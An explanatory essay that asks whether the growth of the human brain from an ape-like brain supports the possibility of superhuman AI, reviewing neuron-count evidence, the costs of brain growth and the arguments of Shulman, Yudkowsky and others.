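# Does the scaling of the human brain explain how superhuman intelligence could arise?

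## How is the growth of the human brain supposed to show that machines can surpass us?

The argument from brain scaling uses the difference between humans and chimpanzees to suggest how far artificial intelligence (AI) could develop. The human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans have developed writing, science and spacecraft, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks for catching termites. If a larger brain of much the same design accounts for the difference, a still larger mind might bring another such gain, and engineers can enlarge a machine far more easily than natural selection could enlarge a skull. A related argument starts from the growth of knowledge. People today know vastly more than people did ten thousand years ago, though their brains have not grown. Machines that learned and invented as well as people might build up knowledge faster,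 including knowledge of how to build better machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a short version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2009). He traced humanity's dominance to its brains and pointed out that brain power, unlike the speed of light, is not a constant of nature, so machines might one day exceed it. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an unusually full version in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*.

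### Terms

Intelligence here means the ability to solve a wide range of cognitive problems. It has no agreed unit of measurement, so "twice as intelligent" has no settled meaning. The most ambitious attempt to measure it is the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance across every task a computer could in principle simulate, weighted towards simpler tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the score to formally support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, but concedes that nobody can compute it.

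Human level means performing about as well as a skilled person across most cognitive tasks. (Genewein and colleagues set a lower bar, the median person.) Superhuman means better than the best humans, either at a named task or, where stated, across most tasks. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was superhuman only at chess. Current AI models are superhuman at many tasks, but their abilities are still uneven, so the first machine to reach human level across most tasks will already be far above it on some.

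A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive domains. This definition follows Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which excludes companies and the scientific community because they do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, so a machine could meet Bostrom's definition but not theirs.

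Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. The study notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quote the book's example of a software copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as the original and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any existing system. A large corporation is the nearest thing we have, although Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful, according to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*. Corporations also show a weakness of the collective form. In the reading-group post's example, when somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, Target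 reacts no faster than the employee standing there.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice, however long they take. To illustrate this kind of gap, we have to compare humans with less intelligent animals. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of the number thirty-seven, a concept that people grasp but that chimpanzees, in his view, cannot represent at all. The growth of the brain matters to the debate mainly because it looks like a past change in the quality of intelligence.

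A neuron is a cell that receives and sends electrical signals, and a synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. An artificial neural network is a program with many simple connected units. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts those numbers over many examples or trials so that the network performs better. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a network. Scaling means making a brain or a model larger, or training it longer, while keeping its basic design the same.

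*Hostages* (2026) gives rough figures for the human brain and the largest neural networks. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and runs on about 20 watts. The networks have 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, and training them takes megawatts for months and some 10<sup>13</sup> words or word fragments. A person encounters perhaps 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> words by adulthood. If one parameter counts as one synapse, which is only a convention, the brain is at least a hundred times larger than the networks. They are trained on at least ten thousand times more text than a person encounters.

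### The premises

The argument from size has five premises.

1. The human brain came from an ape-like brain mainly by enlargement.
2. Enlargement brought a large gain in ability.
3. Growth stopped because of biological costs, and not because the gains had run out.
4. Artificial neural networks also gain from size, and they do not bear those biological costs.
5. Nothing caps minds at the human level.

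If all five are true, superhuman machines are possible. The argument from knowledge adds two more.

6. Minds of fixed size accumulate knowledge over the generations.
7. Machines at human level could accumulate it faster, including knowledge of how to build AI.

If these hold as well, human-level machines could lead to superhuman ones even if nobody learned anything further from making them larger.

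Shulman bases the claim about enlargement on the work of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who dissolves brains and counts the cell nuclei. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) draws on her data and reports that humans stand out among mammals for the number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, yet fit the general mammalian pattern. Shulman compares a bigger brain to a bigger machine learning model and a longer childhood to a longer training run, so a human uses more compute than a chimpanzee on both counts.

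Yudkowsky, who firmly expects superhuman machines, rejects this reading of the brain. He argues that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human ancestor, had been enough to make a human, the change would have taken much less time than it did. He concludes that most of the difference must lie in the brain's algorithms, the procedures that its wiring carries out. But he thinks size mattered too. If better algorithms had only allowed the same thinking with less energy, brains should have shrunk. Instead they grew, even though larger brains use much more energy, which suggests that better algorithms had made extra size more worthwhile. On this view, premise 1 is false as stated, but a modest version of premise 2 still holds.

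Humans also outnumber chimpanzees, talk to one another and write things down. Any part of human success that comes from numbers and language cannot also be credited to the larger brain. So the more the argument relies on premise 6, the less evidence it has for premise 2.

The argument depends especially on premise 3. If brains stopped growing because more neurons no longer helped, the same fossil record would be evidence of a ceiling and would support the opposite conclusion. Shulman instead attributes the limit to the energy and learning time a brain needs. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which muscle and the immune system also need, and it takes years of learning, during which its owner may die. An animal with an even chance of dying in any three months has one chance in 1,024 of surviving a thirty-month childhood. For a company training a network, by contrast,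 the cost of adding chips rises almost linearly.

*From generative AI to the brain* (2025) reaches a similar result from the mathematics of neural networks, where the compute needed for full training grows with the square of the model's size. If an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, a brain twice as large would take 60, and a person with one would trail other people for the first 40 or 50 years. The 60-year figure is probably too high, because a brain twice as large also does roughly twice as much processing in a year, which would cut the time to 30 years. Even so, a 30-year childhood would have been a severe handicap for a hunter-gatherer.

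Other researchers think that the gains themselves diminish. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns, and communication between cells already uses most of the human cortex's energy. Both explanations could be true. Gains too small to justify the energy they required on the savanna might still be worth the money to a firm with a data centre, though the firm would face diminishing returns too.

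Premise 4 combines two claims. Nobody disputes the first, that a neural network is safe from predators and doesn't have to pass through a birth canal. The second, that size does for networks what it did for brains, is much less clear. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) accepts that language models make smaller errors, in a regular way, as they get larger. But it objects that scaling only gets more out of machinery a system already has, whereas brains consist of specialised areas with different wiring, and that structure was there before any learning began. If so, enlarging one design may never produce the abilities that depend on another.

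Genewein and colleagues think machine intelligence is unlikely to plateau at the human level, at least for groups of machines working together. Yudkowsky adds that there is no known reason why building minds should suddenly become harder just past that level. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* takes the opposing view. It follows the biologist John Maynard Smith in treating human intelligence as the product of an evolutionary break brought on by language, rather than as a high point on a scale of primate intelligence. Such a break would weaken any extrapolation from apes to humans to machines. It would not by itself establish a ceiling, since there could be another break above the human level.

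The argument from knowledge looks easier to defend. Capuchin monkeys learn to smash clams with rocks, and others in the group copy them, but Shulman notes that such discoveries tend to get lost. Humans keep their discoveries and add to them. Machines should be even better at this, because a copied program starts with everything the original had learned, whereas a human scientist starts from nothing and needs about twenty years of education. A machine can also work all 168 hours of the week.

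Yudkowsky considers, without endorsing it, the worry that there may not be much left to gain. Perhaps the great step was crossing the threshold from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating some, which can happen only once. A species that already has writing and libraries might then gain little from passing on its knowledge more perfectly. He replies that humans may be one per cent of the way over that threshold rather than ninety-nine, and cites the printing press, which seems to have done more for civilisation than writing had.

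### A proof, an extrapolation and a feedback claim

People who invoke the brain in this debate are often making different inferences from it, and objections to one may leave the others untouched.

The most secure argument is an existence proof. Humans show that general intelligence can arise from matter, and that a blind process of mutation and selection was enough to produce it. This argument needs none of the first four premises, and would stand even if human and ape brains had nothing in common. One objection is that evolution on Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky, and that planets where intelligence failed to evolve have no one to observe the failure. Shulman answers that octopuses became clever along a separate line of descent, and that engineers can skip improbable early steps, such as the origin of cells. *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never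 emulate?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that machines don't have to copy the brain's methods. Deep Blue, for example, found its moves in a very different way from Kasparov.

The existence of the human brain proves only that a human-level mind is possible. Showing that machines could surpass us requires premise 5, or at least a weak form of it that concerns speed. Yudkowsky observes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and use about a million times more energy per operation than physics requires. He infers that a mind could in principle run a million times faster than ours and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If he is right, the mere possibility of superhuman machines does not depend on the history of brain size. However, Yudkowsky would not call a sped-up human a superintelligence, and the claim that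 machines could have better minds as well as faster ones needs other support.

The argument is that intelligence increased as the human brain grew, so it will increase again as machines grow. This extrapolation requires all of the first five premises, so it fails if any of them is false. If the gain came from new wiring, or had already levelled off when the brain stopped growing, we can't use the trend to predict how intelligent larger machines will be.

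The feedback claim is that intelligence can be used to build more intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. This loop, now called recursive self-improvement, requires premises 6 and 7, a machine capable enough to start it, and some room for improvement above the human level. It does not require the human brain to be a scaled-up version of anything. Shulman thinks the loop could start well below human level, with systems that raise the output of human AI researchers by 50 or 100 per cent.

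### Possibility, speed and likelihood

Even a sound argument that superhuman machines are possible would not show how quickly they would follow human-level ones, or how likely anyone is to build them. Yudkowsky describes three possible futures. In the "fizzle", engineers build a machine equal to the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of copies achieve only a little more than one. In the "combustion", machines gradually take over the economy's mental work and growth accelerates; the economist Robin Hanson has predicted that world output would then take between a month and a year to double. In the "explosion", a machine improves its own design and quickly surpasses everyone. All three futures include human-level AI, but they differ in how much each improvement contributes to the next, which we cannot determine from the size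 of a chimpanzee's brain.

In 2009, Bostrom treated when human-level AI would arrive and how quickly superintelligence would follow as separate questions. He did not know whether human-level AI would take decades or centuries, but he expected the step from there to superintelligence to be much quicker. The likelihood of advanced AI depends on another kind of evidence. Shulman gave a relatively high probability to advanced AI within ten years of 2023, mainly because spending on compute was rising unsustainably fast and rapidly passing through the amounts that might be enough. If none of those amounts was enough, he expected progress to fall back to the pace of ordinary economic growth.

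## Is the human brain an enlarged primate brain?

Good evidence supports the part of premise 1 that concerns cell numbers, where the human brain is a large but otherwise normal primate brain. It is harder to show that its wiring is also normal, because the method used to count the cells dissolves the tissue and destroys the wiring.

### How to count neurons

Until 2009, scientists usually wrote that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, but nobody could trace that number to a measurement. The standard way to count cells is stereology, in which researchers cut the tissue into thin slices, count the cells in small sample areas and estimate the total from those counts. In a large brain, the result depends heavily on where the samples fall, because some regions have far more neurons per milligram than others.

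Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent got round this problem in 2005 by making the tissue uniform before sampling it. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They cut the brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves the nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. They add a fluorescent dye that sticks to DNA, shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, count the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope and scale the count up to the total volume. They then use an antibody that binds to a protein in the nuclei of neurons to find what share of the cells are neurons.

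In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel reviewed such counts for more than 30 species. Humans had an average of 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells. The counts also gave each group of animals a neuronal scaling rule, the power law that relates brain mass to number of neurons:

M = c × N<sup>a</sup>

Here M is the mass of the brain, N is its number of neurons, and c and a are constants that differ between groups. If a is 1, a brain with twice the neurons weighs twice as much. If a is more than 1, mass grows faster than the number of neurons, because the neurons also get bigger and further apart.

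Herculano-Houzel's group found that the exponent a is about 1.5 in rodents and 1.0 in primates. So a rodent brain with ten times the neurons is 35 times as large, while a primate brain with ten times the neurons is only 10 or 11 times as large. (The figure of 35 implies an unrounded exponent of about 1.54, since ten to the power of 1.5 is 32.) Large primate brains still have small, densely packed neurons, unlike large rodent brains. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues later estimated a higher primate exponent of 1.13, which would make the primate brain 13 or 14 times as large.

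The rule lets us calculate how heavy a rodent brain would be if it had as many neurons as a human brain. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a rodent brain of 1.5 kg, about the mass of a human one, would have 12 billion neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, or 7.2 times as many. Since 7.2 to the power of 1.5 is about 19, a rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 19 times 1.5 kg, or about 29 kg. With the unrounded exponent, the result is 31 kg.

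We shouldn't take this figure literally. The brain of the capybara, the largest living rodent, weighs about 75 g, so the calculation extrapolates the rule to a brain some 400 times heavier than any living rodent's. The figure also depends on which animals are included. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report an exponent of 1.29 for all the non-primate mammals in their data together, and their equation gives a brain of only about 6 kg for 86 billion neurons. The primate advantage holds up better in the cortex, where the non-primate exponent is 1.58. Humans have about 16 billion cortical neurons in roughly 1.2 kg of cortex. A cortex with the same number of neurons would weigh about 19 kg by the non-primate equation.

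The figure of 86 billion neurons is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men, and calculates that the true average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, and the true average could be from 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference. The contrast with rodents still holds, because even 61 billion is five times as many neurons as a rodent brain of our size would have.

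It is less clear how closely humans fit the primate rule. One equation that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a primate with a human-sized brain, about 50% more than humans have. If that equation is right, the human cortex has fewer neurons than its size would suggest. Either way, there is no sign that humans evolved to pack neurons more densely than other primates do.

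The proportions of the human brain look normal as well. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but contains only 19 per cent of its neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The frontal lobe, long regarded as the source of human superiority, is about as large as one would expect in a great ape with a human-sized brain, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024), a review of the cortex across mammals.

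### Why brain mass and body size mislead

Because the scaling rules differ between groups of mammals, brain mass is a poor guide to ability. A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 g. The chimpanzee has 6 or 7 billion cortical neurons, but the equation that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use for hoofed mammals and whales predicts only about 0.9 billion for the cow. Cortical folding is no better a guide. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that hoofed mammals have a more folded cortex than primates with similar numbers of neurons.

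Many researchers have compared brain size with body size instead. Small rodents and shrews rank highest by simple ratio, with brains of up to 10 per cent of body mass, against 2 per cent in humans. The encephalization quotient, a more refined measure, divides an animal's actual brain mass by the mass expected for its body. Humans score highest among mammals, at about 7. But capuchin monkeys score 2.4 to 4.8 and gorillas and chimpanzees only 1.5 to 3, although gorillas do better than capuchins in cognitive tests. Mahon notes that the scores also change with the species chosen as the standard.

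Herculano-Houzel adds that nobody has explained why having a brain larger than expected for its body should make an animal more intelligent. If intelligence depends on the neurons that aren't needed to run the body, then the number of those neurons matters, and a large brain can have more of them than a small brain with a higher encephalization quotient. She suspects that the gorilla's quotient is low mainly because its body became unusually large for a primate of its brain size. If the great apes are left out, the human brain is within 10 per cent of the size expected for our bodies, based on the other primates in her sample.

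These arguments assume that we already know which animals are cleverer. Herculano-Houzel calls the superiority of monkeys over cows and horses "anecdotally evident", and much of the evidence comparing distant groups is indeed anecdotal. The evidence comparing non-human primates is better. A meta-analysis by Deaner and colleagues, which she cites, found that absolute brain size predicted their cognitive performance better than relative brain size did. But primates with larger brains also tend to have more neurons, so we cannot tell from this result whether brain size or the number of neurons matters.

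### Elephants, whales and birds

Herculano-Houzel proposed in *In the Light of Evolution* that human abilities might come simply from the total number of neurons in the brain, and predicted that humans had more than any other animal. This prediction was soon proved wrong. In 2014, *The elephant brain in numbers*, by Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, reported 257 billion neurons in the African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because the trunk needs so much fine control. The elephant's cortex has only a third as many neurons as ours.

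The hypothesis now concerns the cortex, which is mainly responsible for complex thought. This refinement is sensible, but it was partly based on the elephant data, so those data cannot independently support it. The table gives brain masses and cortical neuron counts listed by Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues. All the counts come from dissolved tissue.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
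|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

The long-finned pilot whale could overturn this ranking. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used stereology on ten animals and estimated an average of 37.2 billion cortical neurons, about twice the human number. It concluded that the number of neurons cannot explain human superiority, at least over whales. If the estimate is right, it is strong evidence against the neuron-count account, because pilot whales have complex social lives but have not shown anything like human reasoning.

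Herculano-Houzel's group thinks the pilot whale estimate is about ten times too high. The group has not counted a pilot whale's neurons, but it predicted that whales would follow the same rule as hoofed mammals and then tested a minke whale. The rule predicted 2.9 billion cortical neurons and the group counted 3.2 billion, whereas stereology had earlier given 12.8 billion. For brains as heavy as those of Mortensen's pilot whales, the same rule gives about 3.5 billion.

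Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the older estimates to undersampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in sample areas so small that many probably had none. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 per brain. But counting too few cells should scatter the estimates in both directions, and Mortensen's estimates for ten whales all fell between 29 and 46 billion neurons. Undersampling alone therefore doesn't explain a tenfold error in one direction.

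The minke count also has weaknesses. It comes from half the brain of a single animal. The researchers find it reassuring that their number of non-neuronal cells roughly agrees with the stereological one, but this is a weak check. If the antibody had missed 9.6 billion neurons, the full difference between the two neuron counts, they would have counted those cells as non-neuronal and raised that total by only 8 per cent. A better reason to trust the antibody is that it worked in the same whale's cerebellum, where it marked 54 billion neurons.

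Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite an older count of fin whale cortex that found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram, about three times their own figure for the minke whale. At that density, a pilot whale's cortex would have roughly 8 billion neurons, half the human number. Humans therefore probably have the most cortical neurons, but the margin is uncertain until someone dissolves a pilot whale's brain to count its neurons.

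Neuron count is a better guide to the intelligence of crows and parrots than brain mass is. Crows and their relatives have brains of 6 to 15 g, but Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, notes that some crows and parrots pack neurons into the forebrain more densely than primates do. According to published counts, a raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex, and a blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion. That is slightly more than a rhesus monkey has in its cortex, although the macaw's brain is far smaller.

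Birds also show the limits of neuron count as a measure of intelligence. Ravens have about a fifth as many neurons as chimpanzees, yet crows and their relatives can also use tools. Their pallium consists of clusters of cells, whereas the mammalian cortex has six layers. Two different layouts can therefore support clever behaviour, and the bird layout may get more out of each neuron.

### What else changed

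These counts would not reveal a change in the neurons themselves. Lancaster's review compares humans with other great apes, the comparison that matters most for premise 1. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons, and these neurons have longer, more branched dendrites (the fibres on which a neuron receives most of its signals) and about four times as many spines (the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses form).

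If both figures are right, the number of these connections rose about eightfold while the brain grew only about threefold. By Lancaster's figures, then, human cortex has more connections per gram. This conflicts with *In the Light of Evolution*, where Herculano-Houzel read the little evidence then available as showing that synapse density is constant across species.

However, Lancaster finds few signs of new parts. The human cortex has the same layers as the cortex of other apes, and the same types of cell in the same proportions. Other primates have counterparts of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the regions associated with human speech. Researchers have several times proposed that a type of neuron is unique to humans, but have usually then found it in other mammals. The "rosehip" neuron was still a candidate when Lancaster wrote, but only because nobody had looked for it in other primates.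 Lancaster suggests that evolution mostly added more of the repeating units that make up the cortex, along with more specialised areas.

Other research finds larger differences, but it compares humans with rodents, which are more distant relatives. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on living tissue that surgeons removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. Human cortical neurons can fire up to 338 times a second on average, compared with 215 in mice, and their signals hold their shape better during long bursts. At one type of synapse, each human contact has about six sites that can release a chemical signal, compared with 1.6 in rats, so the human synapse is less likely to run out of the chemical during heavy use.

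*Of mice and men* (Kanari, Shi et al., 2025) tested whether human neurons are just enlarged mouse neurons by comparing the shapes of cells from the upper layers of the cortex. Human cells are larger and further apart, but they also have many more branches close to the cell body, and stretching a mouse neuron to human size doesn't reproduce that pattern. In the team's computer models of the two networks, the largest fully connected group had 13 neurons in the human model and 10 in the mouse model. The shapes came from real cells, but the researchers picked the connections at random from the places where branches passed close to one another, so the group sizes show what the shapes would allow, not what any brain contains.

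Comparing humans with mice can't show what made us different from chimpanzees, because a feature that humans have and mice lack may be shared by every ape, or every monkey. Mahon argues that the main cell types, their electrical behaviour and the basic circuits are strikingly similar across mammals. Dendrites are longer and have more spines in most large-brained species, so some of the difference between humans and mice may come with brain size.

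The genetic evidence points more clearly to size. Lancaster calculates that a human fetus must produce almost 3 million more cortical neurons an hour than another ape's fetus to end up with 8 billion more. The likely cause is a larger pool of progenitors, the dividing cells that produce neurons, and a longer period of production. This may not require many new genetic instructions, since one extra round of division at the start would double the pool. Two genes found only in the human lineage, *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL*, increase the number of progenitors in experiments. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes another cause, extra copies of a short protein-coding sequence, but this is a hypothesis about monkeys and apes in general as well as humans.

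The larger number of progenitors and the extra neurons are changes in size. The faster firing, the more reliable synapses and the branching near the cell body are changes in design, though they may be much older than our species. The extra spines are harder to classify, because an engineer would probably call a network bigger if every unit had four times as many connections, but its wiring would also have changed.

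Enlarging a primate brain can change its wiring even if the scaling rules stay the same. In primates with larger cortices, a smaller share of cortical neurons send fibres to distant regions. *In the Light of Evolution* gives a scaling rule by which ten times as many neurons would cut that share by about 30 per cent. A human brain therefore relies more on local processing than a small monkey's does.

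### Was there time for a new design?

One argument for enlargement is based on the speed of the brain's growth rather than on cell counts. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins has argued that the human cortex grew too fast for evolution to have redesigned it, because copying an existing unit many times is faster than inventing a new one. By Mahon's figures, hominin brains grew from about 450 cubic centimetres to between 1,350 and 1,500 in the past 3 million years, which is a short time to evolve a new organ.

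Three million years is probably too short for a wholly new kind of cortex to evolve, but the old one could have improved in many small ways in that time. At 25 years a generation, 3 million years is 120,000 generations, and a change in how far dendrites branch or how long synapses stay adjustable might need only a few mutations. Together, such changes could add up to a much better way of learning.

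Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same fossils, arguing that the brain grew too slowly for enlargement alone to be the explanation. Both arguments depend on how fast natural selection can improve the brain's wiring. Nobody has measured that, so the same 3 million years can be read as too short for better wiring to evolve or too long for enlargement alone.

*Homo floresiensis* gives some support to the idea that wiring matters. This human relative was about a metre tall and lived on an Indonesian island until around 50,000 years ago. Its brain was only about 430 cubic centimetres, the size of a chimpanzee's, and by the primate rule would have had roughly 25 billion neurons, yet Mahon credits the species with sophisticated tools. Its neurons may have been better organised than a chimpanzee's, although stone tools are weak evidence of what their makers could understand.

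### What a neuron count cannot detect

Yudkowsky also objects to the way people use Herculano-Houzel's results. He argues that someone who measures only the number of neurons and their energy use will find that humans are special only in those respects. The measurements would be the same even if the fine circuitry had improved enormously. Similarly, two computers with identical chips can differ in how well they play chess because they run different programs.

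This is a good objection to the claim that the counts prove the algorithm stayed the same. It is weaker against the wider evidence, because comparisons of cell types, layers and gene activity could have shown a major reorganisation between humans and other apes, and mostly haven't. But these methods don't measure how strongly each neuron affects the others, and much of what a brain has learned must be stored in those strengths. A better learning rule could also leave the cell types and layers unchanged.

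Dinosaurs had large bodies and a very long time to evolve larger brains, yet their brains did not grow quickly. Yudkowsky infers from this that their brains' algorithms gained little from more neurons. If he is right, something about the human lineage must have made extra neurons unusually useful.

In a written exchange with Yudkowsky, Shulman suggests another explanation, that large animals may have had less use for intelligence. He says the correlation between IQ and job performance in people is about 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but only about 0.2 for simple manual work. An animal that has no hands, or that spends its day grazing, might gain even less. If the figure for an elephant or an orca were 0.05 or 0.1, which are guesses, he estimates that extra intelligence would bring them 4 to 10 times less benefit. Shulman also admits that elephants have about 40 times our body mass,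 which makes a larger brain easier for them to support and weakens his explanation.

He sees the dense packing of neurons in birds and primates as a hardware improvement. It gives them more neurons per gram and lets signals cross the brain sooner because the distances are shorter. He leans towards explaining intelligence by size, experience and what an animal is motivated to learn, but says that the biological evidence doesn't cleanly establish this. According to Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who took part in the debate and summarized it, Yudkowsky thinks that chimpanzees lack a general kind of cognition that appeared at some point in human evolution.

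The neuron counts don't settle this disagreement, but they raise a problem for any explanation based on size alone. A chimpanzee has a little over twice as many cortical neurons as a baboon, and a human has about two and a half times as many as a chimpanzee. These proportional increases are nearly the same, and all three species have the same basic kind of cortex. Yet humans outdo chimpanzees by far more than chimpanzees outdo baboons. The difference could come from a better algorithm in the human brain, from language needing a certain number of neurons before it works at all, or from the knowledge that people began to pass on once they could talk.

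## Why did human ancestors' brains grow, and why did the growth stop?

Natural selection favours a larger brain only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, measured in surviving offspring. According to Premise 3, human brains stopped growing because of the drawbacks, and more neurons would still have been useful. Most of the evidence fits this, but it doesn't show how useful the extra neurons would have been.

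### What a large brain costs

The brain uses about a fifth of an adult's energy and 65 per cent of a newborn's, according to Scientific American. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees use about 9 per cent of their energy on their brains, yet they may have to look for food for eight hours a day. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shulman says that somebody who needed a fifth less food was much more likely to survive a famine.

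In an interview with Scientific American, Herculano-Houzel credits cooking with providing the energy for a larger brain. Cooking makes food easier to digest and, by her account, began about 1.5 million years ago. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) describes an older proposal, the expensive-tissue hypothesis, in which better food allowed the gut to shrink, which freed energy for the brain. Both ideas explain where the energy came from, but not why it went into brains instead of muscle or more children. Cooking may also have begun too late to start the growth, because *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026), a review of the fossil skulls, puts the first sustained increase at about 2 million years ago.

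Large heads also make birth dangerous. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* lists two adjustments with drawbacks, a remodelled female pelvis and a shorter pregnancy, which means human babies are born early compared with other primates.

A large brain is of little use until it has learned something, and the animal may die before then. In Shulman's example, half of a small animal's surviving young die every three months. A childhood of thirty months therefore means ten halvings, and only 1 in 1,024 survives it, compared with 1 in 2 for a childhood of three months. To make up the difference, a slow learner that reached adulthood would have to raise 512 times as many young as a fast one, and learning to use sticks or stones as tools would not make that possible.

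The chance of surviving childhood therefore falls exponentially as childhood lengthens, but how steeply it falls depends on the death rate. If only 5 per cent of children died each year, 46 per cent would survive a childhood of fifteen years. A long period of learning is nearly worthless to a mouse but practical for a large, long-lived animal. Shulman thinks that our ancestors were such animals, and that language and tools made their years of learning more valuable. Even human childhoods look short under a rule for matching a neural network's size to its training data. Using that rule, he estimates that a brain as large as ours would justify many millions of years of education. His argument doesn't explain why elephants, which also live long and grow up slowly, never developed technology. Octopuses also seem to count against it, since they are clever although most live only a year or two.

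The last obstacle Shulman describes is mutation. Every child has some new mutations, and together the harmful ones damage every system in the body. Selection removes them only when their carriers die early or have fewer children, so it removes the most harmful ones fastest. If malaria kills more people than slow thinking does, selection will first remove the mutations that weaken resistance to malaria, while many that slightly impair the brain persist. When a useful new gene spreads, such as one for digesting milk, it can also carry along a harmful one nearby on the same stretch of DNA. So our brains probably work less well than their design would allow, and could be improved somewhat without being enlarged.

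### A brain for holding knowledge

According to the cultural brain hypothesis, larger brains made up for these disadvantages by holding more knowledge, which animals can work out alone or learn from others. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. The model has three main assumptions: a larger brain makes survival harder, a larger brain can hold more knowledge, and knowledge, whether of food, predators or tools, helps an animal to survive or to have more young.

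Their computer simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals, which have tiny brains and no knowledge. Each newborn inherits its parent's brain size and its parent's tendency to copy others or learn alone, with occasional mutations. It learns once, may learn again from an older member of the group, sometimes moves to another group, and then dies or reproduces. The maximum risk of death rises with the square of brain size, so an individual with no knowledge has a 25 per cent risk of dying if its brain size is 50 and is certain to die if it is 100. Knowledge lowers the risk, but brain size limits how much an individual can know. The researchers ran each simulation for 200,000 generations, or about 5 to 6 million years of human evolution.

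At first the individuals learn by themselves, because there is nothing worth copying. Under some conditions their brains grow, since a larger brain finds out more. Once the older generation knows enough, copying it works better than learning from scratch, and selection favours the copiers. Groups that know more can feed more members, and a larger group has more knowledge to copy. A longer youth then becomes worthwhile, because the young can learn from whoever knows most and not only from their parents. Copying is inexact, so a pupil occasionally ends up with something better than the teacher had, and the next generation copies that. As knowledge accumulates, larger brains become useful for holding it, which allows still more to be retained. In the end a group may know things that almost no member could have worked out alone in a lifetime.

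This runaway growth occurred under only a small part of the range of conditions that Muthukrishna and colleagues explored. When populations began as solitary learners, copying had to be almost perfect, because losses compound. If each generation passed on 85 per cent of what it knew and added nothing, less than half would remain after five generations. Individuals also had to share reproduction fairly evenly. Where a few had most of the young, populations tended to evolve large-brained solitary learners, lose the variation that might have led to copying, and die out. Ancestors had to be inventive enough to produce something worth copying, but not so inventive that copying was pointless. Finally, knowledge had to bring enough benefit in their environment to sustain the brain that held it.

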